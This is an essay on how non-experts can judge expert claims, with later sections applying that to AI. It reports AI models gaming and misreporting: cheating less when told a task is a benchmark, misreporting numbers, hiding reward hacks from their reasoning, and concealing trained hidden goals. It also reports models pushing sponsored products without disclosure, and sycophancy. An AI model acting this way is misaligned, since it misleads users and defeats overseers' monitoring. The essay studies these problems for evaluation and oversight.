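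Credentials are also better at screening out incompetent people than at settling disputes between experts. If 90% of competent candidates pass an exam and 30% of incompetent ones do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise a patient's confidence that a doctor is competent from 50% to 75%. But if two rival doctors have both passed, the exam favours neither. Exams mostly cover settled questions, not the open ones experts tend to disagree about. Aaronson and Fortnow both have doctorates and long careers in complexity theory, so their credentials don't help a layperson decide which of them is right about P versus NP.

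### Who certifies the certifiers?

A patient who relies on a medical board needs some reason to trust the board. If the reason is that a university approves of it, the patient needs a reason to trust the university. Levy objects that relying on meta-experts, who judge other experts, risks raising the novice's question again, since people who disagree about which expert to trust are unlikely to agree about which meta-experts are reliable. He thinks both sides of a lasting dispute already pay attention to credentials, but each respects those from institutions it trusts. Dissenters can also find allies with real qualifications. Opponents of COVID vaccines, for example, advertise the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

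Goldman stops the regress by pointing out that novices can sometimes verify a few experts directly, by seeing that their predictions come true or their repairs work. If those experts train others, the trainees plausibly acquire similar knowledge and methods. If the verified experts vouch for colleagues they didn't train, that is evidence about the colleagues too. A few checks can therefore support trust in many people.

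The support weakens with each generation of training. If nine in ten trainees of a competent teacher become competent, and no trainees of an incompetent one do, only 59% of the fifth generation will be competent. Goldman accepts that some experts teach better or certify more strictly than others, so a novice has reason to find out about training programmes. He doesn't discuss another gap in the chain. A surgeon whose patients recover has shown that she can operate, but not that she can recognize other good surgeons. To check that, someone would have to compare the results of surgeons she recommended with those of surgeons she didn't.

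So Goldman's answer works best where somebody keeps checking results further down the chain. It does less to answer Levy, who is mainly concerned with disputes where the two sides disagree about what the results were.

### What American judges do with experts

Courts have had to make rules for handling this problem. In the United States, a judge decides whether a scientific expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear, though the judge is usually a novice too.

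From 1923 to 1993 the governing test came from *Frye v. United States*. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to use the result of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court refused because the method had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". A judge could apply this test without understanding physiology, by finding out what physiologists and psychologists thought. But the result depends on whom the judge counts as part of the field. If the judge counts only people who give lie detector tests for a living, the method will probably pass. The Supreme Court acknowledged this problem in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), observing that general acceptance among astrologers would not make astrology reliable.

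In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Their experts had impressive credentials, but relied partly on a reanalysis of earlier studies that nobody had published. The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with a list of factors, none of them necessary or sufficient:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
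- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Peer review and general acceptance are again the opinions of other experts, as Goldman points out. Testing and error rates concern results, so they could supply the anchor that his answer to the regress needs. But the judge has to be able to assess them. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, confessed that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. When the case went back to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges now had to "resolve disputes among respected, well-credentialed scientists about matters squarely within their expertise". (His court excluded the families' experts a second time.)

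Rehnquist seems to have been right about his fellow judges. In a study published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates, while most understood peer review and general acceptance. Judges may do better in court, where lawyers can explain these ideas to them. Still, many seem comfortable only with the factors that depend on other experts' judgment.

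### Do people with better credentials do better work?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence that an exam can measure something useful. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared newly trained hospital doctors in the United States by their scores on the internal medicine board exam. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Hospital patients usually get whichever doctor is on shift, so the high scorers are unlikely to have simply attracted healthier people. However, several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the exam.

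Gray and colleagues also found that the ratings supervisors gave the doctors during training did not predict which patients would die. One might have expected these ratings to be worth more than a written test, since the supervisors were experts who had watched the doctors at work. Even the exam is not much use to a patient choosing between two doctors. If 35 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die in the first week, an 8% reduction means about three fewer deaths.

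In *House of Cards* (1994), the psychologist Robyn Dawes accepted that therapy helps people but denied that therapists with more training, higher degrees or longer experience help them more. Goldman calls the book a "devastating critique" of the mental health profession. In a well-known 1979 experiment, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley sent some troubled college students to experienced therapists and others to professors who had no training in therapy but were chosen for their warmth. On average, the professors' clients improved as much as the therapists' did.

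Each of these groups had only about fifteen students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and it doesn't show that a kind professor could treat schizophrenia. But Dawes also drew on a larger body of research, which suggests that novices can misjudge a credential even when they check results. A client who recovers under a licensed therapist seems to have checked the result, as Goldman recommends, but can't tell whether an unlicensed helper would have done as well. To find out what a credential is worth, one has to compare people who have it with people who don't.

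The two professions' credentials probably test different things. A board exam tests whether a doctor knows which treatment works for a given illness, which clinical trials have often settled. Much of what therapists had to learn for their degrees was theory, and if Dawes is right, it made little difference to whether their clients got better.

### Benchmarks as examinations

AI systems also take exams, called benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of problems with a way of marking the answers, and developers publish their models' scores much as doctors display certificates. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model writes code to fix each problem, and a computer runs tests on the result. The set is called "Verified" because programmers screened the problems to make sure they were fair.

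In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to the research institute Epoch AI in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had already seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this if, for example, it requires a function name that the problem never mentions.

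Together these faults can make a high score a bad sign. If the tests wrongly reject good solutions to one problem in ten, a model that solves everything by its own reasoning will score about 90%, while a model that has memorized the programmers' original fixes can score 100%, because the tests accept those. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might reflect better memory rather than better programming. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which, and it took an audit by experts to find out.

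### Outside evaluators

A benchmark also can't show whether a company is right to call its models safe. For that, the public relies on evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews developers' claims about them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR gave its opinion of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

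METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. METR's main reason for agreeing will also stop applying as models improve.

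METR has previously agreed with an Anthropic conclusion while rejecting the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used, and METR found that the sample was too small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research.

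This is what one hopes for from a meta-expert, but the reviewers depended on the company they were reviewing. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, which usually makes a favourable verdict less informative, since readers don't know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. But Anthropic removed nothing, and the harsh criticisms it allowed are some evidence that it was not filtering.

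METR's evaluators had much closer access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had left things out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside experts cannot check that judgement against the redacted evidence. Much of this evidence was also ambiguous, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

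*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what counts as passing. Accountants and medical boards, by contrast, have had generations to develop their standards. Nobody yet knows whether an AI company that passes an audit is less likely to cause harm than one that fails.

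### A panel of cryptographers

Sometimes the meta-experts can examine an AI system's finished work. In November 2026 Anthropic shared results on lattice cryptography, which protects messages with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers hope it will withstand quantum computers. An Anthropic model had found a quantum attack on a group of these problems, including some closely related to those behind two American standards. A computer had checked the proofs, but someone still had to judge what they meant for the standards.

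A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), did so two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. The attack gains its advantage as the components of a system get larger, but the standards increase security by adding more components of a fixed size. Against even the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks require.

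The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate this cost. Even if relying on AI to assess AI is circular, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of many billions without changing the conclusion. The panel is less sure about the future. It expects someone to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote on 5 December that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and disclosed in the same statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The systems had survived years of attempts by human cryptographers, which was evidence of their strength, but only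 against attackers no better than those cryptographers.

### When the examiner knows less than the candidate

Marchal and colleagues warn that critical review of AI systems by human peers could become obsolete as the systems take over more of the work of producing knowledge. Examiners do not always have to be as good as the candidate. Anyone with an answer key can mark an exam, and a proof checker can confirm a proof no mathematician could have found. But an examiner with neither has to judge the work itself, and if no human matches the system, a human expert's approval may show only that the expert found no mistake.

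Failures are difficult to interpret as well. A system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. This matters for verdicts like METR's, which rest on what models apparently cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

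A driver who normally speeds can pass a driving test by recognizing it and slowing down, but a doctor can't answer a hard question about kidneys just by knowing it's a test. Tests of how an AI system behaves are like the driving test. If an untrustworthy model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real, it has less than one chance in a thousand of behaving well throughout ten tests that it takes to be real. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its chance of a clean record is 60%. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the model was trustworthy should then be only 63% confident after seeing a clean record. A hundred tests would help a great deal, unless the same features give them all away as tests.

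There is some evidence that this has started to happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's latest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, an obvious opportunity to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that this was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single situation, and peralice calls it very tentative. When an automatic grader marked some of the model's answers as cheating, peralice read what the model had written about them and at first blamed the grader. After looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

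Evaluators can try to get around this by looking inside the model. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural tests, the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced something it did, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers don't know how far to discount the model's good behaviour.

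The 43% is itself a verdict, because another AI model did the scoring. Developers can test a judge like this on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, where they already know the right answer. The track record this gives the judge covers only the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant.

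## When should an expert's interests count against what they say?

A surgeon with top marks in her board exam may still earn more if her patient has the operation. Goldman's fourth cue is evidence of an expert's interests and biases. He argues that a novice is justified in trusting one expert more than a rival if the novice has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and no other basis for preferring either. He draws this from the common-sense view that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses credibility.

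The conditions limit when the rule applies. A patient who looks up the surgeon's income but not the physician's will have no evidence that the physician is biased, because she never looked. To apply the rule fairly, she has to look equally hard at both. If the surgeon also has a much better record, the rule no longer applies, because the patient has another basis for choosing. Goldman also doesn't say how much more to trust the unbiased expert.

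An interest can distort an expert's judgement without making the expert lie. Goldman gives the example of an expert whom defendants regularly hire as a witness in a certain type of lawsuit. Her future work depends on giving strong testimony today, and she may come to believe sincerely in whatever helps the defence. Interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. In the United States, for instance, drug companies have to report their payments to doctors, and anyone can look these up online.

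### Who pays for the study

Goldman's evidence comes from a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% (9 of 24) reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% (1 of 20) of those funded by drug companies. The samples were small, and the reports were economic analyses of whether a drug is worth its cost, which leave more room for judgement than a count of how many patients survived.

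Later research covers far more studies and finds a smaller difference. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a Cochrane review (a systematic survey of the evidence) of drug and medical device studies. Industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. They scored no worse on the usual measures of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A sponsor can get a good result in ways these measures miss, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. In 2022 Feng Xie and Ting Zhou examined about 8,000 economic analyses and found that industry-funded ones were considerably more likely to conclude that a treatment was good value.

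An example with partly invented numbers shows how much evidence a company-funded conclusion might provide. Suppose half of new cancer drugs are worth their price. Independent reports are unfavourable for about 10% of the good drugs and 66% of the bad ones, while company-funded reports are unfavourable for 1% and 9%. The overall rates of unfavourable conclusions are then 38% and 5%, which match what Friedberg and colleagues found. A favourable independent report raises the probability that a drug is good from 50% to 73%, but a favourable company-funded report raises it only to 52%. An unfavourable report lowers it to 13% if independent and 10% if company-funded.

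An expert's interest mainly weakens the claims that serve it. Their word can be worth at least as much as anyone else's when they speak against that interest. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column on communicating risk, advises people who want to convince sceptics to pick an expert who would be expected to lean towards the opposite view. But the novice has to know which conclusion the expert's interest favours. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified looks like an admission against interest because OpenAI helped create the benchmark, but it would look less like one if a competitor had the highest score.

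The sponsorship figures do not prove that money changes anyone's conclusions, because companies may pay mostly for studies of drugs they already have good reason to think will do well. If so, a sponsored report could be as trustworthy as an independent one, and the sponsorship itself would be a mildly good sign about the drug. A patient who sees only the percentages can't tell how much of the gap comes from companies' choices about which studies to fund.

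### Why an interest does not refute a claim

Someone with an interest in a claim can still be right about it. The interest matters when a novice is taking that person's word. A mechanic may make money from selling a new battery, but this hardly matters to a driver who can see that the headlights won't turn on. Similarly, Anthropic has a large commercial interest in looking good at mathematics, but this gives nobody a reason to doubt a machine-checked theorem.

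It is possible to discount an expert's claims too much because of their interests. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in who had paid for them. Doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug when they read that industry had funded the trial, and the effect was as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones. They may have been too suspicious of the rigorous trials, which give a sponsor fewer opportunities to influence the result. But their suspicion was not obviously a mistake, because Lundh and colleagues found that the usual measures of quality don't explain why sponsored studies report more favorable results.

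### When both sides have something to gain

Goldman concedes that both experts in a dispute often have interests that compromise them. The surgeon earns money by operating, but the physician may keep a paying patient by advising against it. *Expert Disagreement* holds that experts are always biased, and lists ideology, peer pressure and the wish to be consistent alongside money. If so, a novice will rarely find an unbiased expert to prefer and has to compare the biases instead, which Goldman thinks is legitimate when the difference is not negligible. But comparing a consulting fee with a lifetime's commitment to a theory is difficult, and people tend to notice the interests of whichever side they already distrust. (Each side in the dispute over climate change accuses the other of being in it for the money.)

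Goldman is more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because novices are so unlikely to notice them. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding might habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. Goldman also cites feminist philosophers who argue that when a field excludes certain points of view, its researchers may fail to collect some kinds of evidence or to see why they matter.

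A shared bias limits how much agreement can prove. Suppose there is a one in five chance that everyone in a field would support a claim even if it were false, because their grants depend on supporting it. Their unanimous support is then at most five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, however large the field is. A novice who starts from even odds should be at most about 83% confident on that evidence alone. Experts from a rival field may allege such a bias, but they may be competing for the same grants, and the novice will struggle to judge whether they are right.

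In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi objects more generally that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. Doctors, like patients, choose differently depending on whether a treatment's results are described as a gain or a loss, and the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their judgements. Mizrahi also searched for studies of experts, novices and bias, and none of the 17 relevant ones found experts immune to it. He concludes that an expert's judgement that something is true is not even defeasible evidence for it.

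Mizrahi's conclusion doesn't follow, because his argument assumes that a judgement counts as evidence only if the expert lacks the biases that novices have. A doctor can be swayed by how someone describes an operation and still be right far more often than her patient. Some of the studies in his sample also found that experts were less biased than novices, though not immune. Fingerprint examiners, for instance, resisted misleading background information better than untrained people did, but in another study experts overweighted signs of illness even more than novices did. *Expertise and bias* describes further research that supports Mizrahi's sample and research that counts against it, including a 2003 study in which hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along how things would turn out, was markedly lower in experts.

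Cognitive biases that experts share are little help in choosing between two of them, since both presumably have them. But these biases do give a patient reason to ask each doctor about an operation in more than one way, for example by asking both how many patients survive and how many die.

### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in 2005 with jars of coins. People who had seen a jar briefly from a distance estimated its value, with help from an adviser who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

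The advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with a reason to aim high suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and because disclosure made them feel freer to mislead.

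Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it to follow the advice. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient might do better to look up a surgeon's payments herself and decide at home.

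These experiments used small sums and advisers whom people would never meet again. When Susannah Rose and colleagues had a medical centre write to patients about their doctors' payments from industry, the patients learned about the payments but did not trust their doctors any less. Experts may not react much either. In 2019 Leslie John and colleagues reported that telling a medical journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no detectable effect on how they rated the papers.

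Disclosure seems to work better on the adviser than on the audience. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure has this effect only when the adviser can give up the interest, and a surgeon, for example, can't easily stop being paid for surgery.

### What interests does a chatbot serve?

Mizrahi suggests that people could rely on algorithms and AI systems instead of biased experts. An AI system earns no fee for recommending an operation, but its developer has commercial aims, and any company that builds a product on it may too. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October there were more than 100,000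 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

An advertisement beside an answer is less of a problem for a novice than an answer that favours the advertiser. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses separate systems to choose advertisements and write replies. OpenAI gives the technical reason that a fault in the advertising system should not delay an answer. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, doubts that such limits will last, because OpenAI has reserved the right to add other formats and ways for businesses to interact with users.

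Language models can favour a sponsor if a company asks them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which a model acts as a travel site's booking assistant. Its instructions mention that the site has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can offer a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or a comparable one for $500–700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%.

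The models also often failed to disclose the interest. When a user had already asked to book the cheaper flight, the ten models brought up the sponsored one 42% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they did not make the sponsorship clear. In another test, the models had instructions to promote certain payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. The models promoted such loans in 96% of conversations, and two older OpenAI models did so every time.

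These results show that people using a chatbot on a company's website can't assume it will act in their interest. Most of the models were small, and all of them were following a company's instructions, so the results aren't evidence that ChatGPT or any other popular chatbot favours advertisers.

Maier and colleagues also found that the ten models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. The table shows both prices, so the user can judge which flight is better without relying on the model's recommendation. The same request would do less for a patient comparing two operations, because she can't judge most of what the table would contain. It also wouldn't help someone who never learns that there is an alternative to a payday loan.

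Disclosure has the same weakness with AI advisers as with human ones. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, argues that a message with a short disclosure banner can still be worded to steer people towards whatever pays the highest commission, and that product teams have a reason to make the banner easy to miss. Companies usually test such messages by counting bookings, which can't show whether a booking suited the traveller or earned the platform a good commission.

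### Telling users what they want to hear

Training can bias an AI system even when no advertiser pays for it. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards agreement, which leads to sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. That year Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of the actions users described about 50% more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, so a novice's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

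Sycophancy also affects factual answers. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues objected to three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases. They corrected a wrong answer in 44% of all cases and abandoned a correct one in 15%. Newer models may do better or worse.

A drug company's interest biases it in the same direction whoever is asking, but a sycophantic AI system favours whatever the user seems to believe. Its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the user is right, though its disagreement may be informative. A user can test for sycophancy by asking the same question in two separate conversations and suggesting a different answer each time. If the system agrees both times, it was only reflecting the user's view.

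### Looking for aims that a system does not state

Some biases might not show up in ordinary use. For example, a model could favour one country's interests only when a question touches on them, and deny it when asked. Researchers study how to find such biases by training models to have them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and deferring to users who are wrong. Some models learned from examples of the behaviour, others from invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to it.

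An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that affect ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, but identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs.

The best additional tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. It removed the chat format and had the model continue many different text openings written by another AI model. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it in this setting. Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped less. The best tool's gains came mostly from models trained on documents. Models trained on examples were harder to expose, and real training might resemble either method.

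Such an audit gives only moderate reassurance. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and the audit detects 58% of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still about 10%. The real chance could be higher, because the investigator in this experiment knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A stronger investigator would presumably do better, but a developer's most capable model might also hide things better than the models in this experiment did.

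### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can also check that reasoning for undisclosed influences. But the reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

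Trying to train bad intentions out of a model's reasoning may make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model Google released, in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, also applied to the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this was an accident. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

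If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how much there was, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Similarly, a hospital that punished doctors for declaring payments from drug companies could expect fewer declarations but perhaps no fewer payments.

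Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. A user who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on how that reasoning looked, and in this case the developer had done so by accident.

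## Can a layperson check an expert's track record?

A patient who can't judge a surgeon's reasoning or tell what is influencing it can still ask how the surgeon's earlier patients did. Track records are the last of the five cues, and Goldman thinks they may be a novice's best evidence. By a track record he means an expert's past answers, not publications or prizes.

By definition, a novice seems unable to check an expert's track record. Scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing which ones were right, and a novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on. Scoring only exoteric statements, which anyone can check, doesn't obviously help, because such statements hardly seem to belong to a field of expertise.

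### How an answer becomes checkable

Goldman replies that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to someone's position, which can change with time. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see whether it was right. If an astronomer keeps making such predictions and keeps being right, other people can conclude that she has some way of knowing that they lack, without having to learn what it is.

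A layperson can check repairs in a similar way. Few people can say in advance what will fix a broken air conditioner, but afterwards everyone in the room can feel whether it works. Goldman adds that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. This comparison matters more for patients than for air conditioners, because many illnesses pass without treatment.

An expert might also succeed by luck, but Goldman points out that this is unlikely when a question has many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that didn't. If each question had 100 equally plausible answers, someone guessing would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting three in a row right. The medical example is weaker, because several drugs may relieve the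 same illness and a quack who gives everyone painkillers will often seem to have chosen well. The moon landing is more convincing, because almost any other series of steps would have failed.

### How luck can look like skill

Luck is much harder to rule out with yes-or-no questions. Someone who guesses on ten of them has a 1 in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) chance of getting them all right, so if 1,024 people guess, on average one will have a perfect score. If that person starts a newsletter, subscribers will see the ten correct predictions but not the other 1,023 people's results.

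How confident the subscribers should be in the forecaster's skill depends on how common skill is. Suppose a skilled forecaster is right 90% of the time, and so gets ten in a row right about 35% of the time. If one forecaster in 100 is skilled and the rest are guessing, a forecaster with a perfect record is 78% likely to be skilled. If only one in 1,000 is skilled, the probability is 26%.

Stories about successful AI systems raise the same problem. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. At fair odds, any betting strategy has at most a 35 in 2 million chance of doing this, or about 1 in 57,000. But a great many people bet on such markets, and the winners are the ones who talk about it, so the story alone doesn't establish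 that the AI is skilled. Alexander believes the founder, partly because past trends had suggested that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. If skilled AI forecasters are already common, luck is a less likely explanation.

A high percentage of correct answers can also be misleading. Someone who predicts every morning that there will be no eclipse that day will be right nearly every time without knowing any astronomy. A novice therefore has to compare an expert's record with the score a person could get without any expertise.

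### What Tetlock found by keeping score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made this comparison for political experts. In the 1980s he was struck that eminent analysts disagreed so fundamentally about the course of the cold war. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what people even meant by the word "expert".

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected about 82,000 forecasts from them over roughly twenty years. He asked for probabilities on questions with definite answers, typically whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same, because pundits often say that something "might" happen, which no outcome can refute.

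Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored experts' forecasts of political and economic events. On average, the experts did worse than if they had assigned equal probability to each of the three possible outcomes. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they considered nearly certain did not happen. They were hardly better at forecasting in their own specialties than outside them, and those whom journalists consulted most tended to do worse. A novice would have needed the forecasting records to find the better forecasters, because credentials and fame did not identify them.

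These results show that expertise about how things are may be poor evidence of an ability to predict what will happen next. They don't show that the experts knew nothing, since someone can understand a country's history and institutions very well and still be unable to predict its next election, perhaps because nobody can.

In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began a larger study, the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. After each year, the researchers labeled the top 2% "superforecasters". If the scores had depended only on luck, about 2% of this group would have finished in the top 2% again the following year, but about 70% did. Working in teams with other top forecasters probably helped them, but luck cannot explain the difference. A novice can apply the same test by counting only the predictions someone made after becoming famous for earlier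 ones.

### When experts copy the winners

Even with perfect records, people can fail to identify the best experts if they act on those records too soon. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer model of a scientific community. Each simulated scientist tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, some more carefully than others.

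The scientists also predict each toss, and everyone can see everyone else's average score. The penalty for a prediction is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, so someone who gave heads a 70% chance loses 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. Scientists then move their opinions towards those of the people with the best records so far. Some consult only the top 5% of the community and others as many as half, and they also differ in how much they rely on other people.

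Huang ran this model 600 times, usually for 100 rounds, and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked one another but relied only on their own tosses. The scientists who learned from one another were less accurate on average, and those consulted most were much less likely to be the most accurate.

Two assumptions together drive this result: scientists act on short records, and most of them copy the same few people. After a few tosses, the best records belong largely to whoever has been lucky. Everyone else moves towards these people's opinions, and once opinions are similar, track records can barely separate them. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A scientist who gives heads a 70% chance will stand out from one who says 50% after about 84 tosses, but it takes about 8,400 to stand out from one who says 72%. ("Standing out" here means that the expected difference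 in average score is twice its standard error.)

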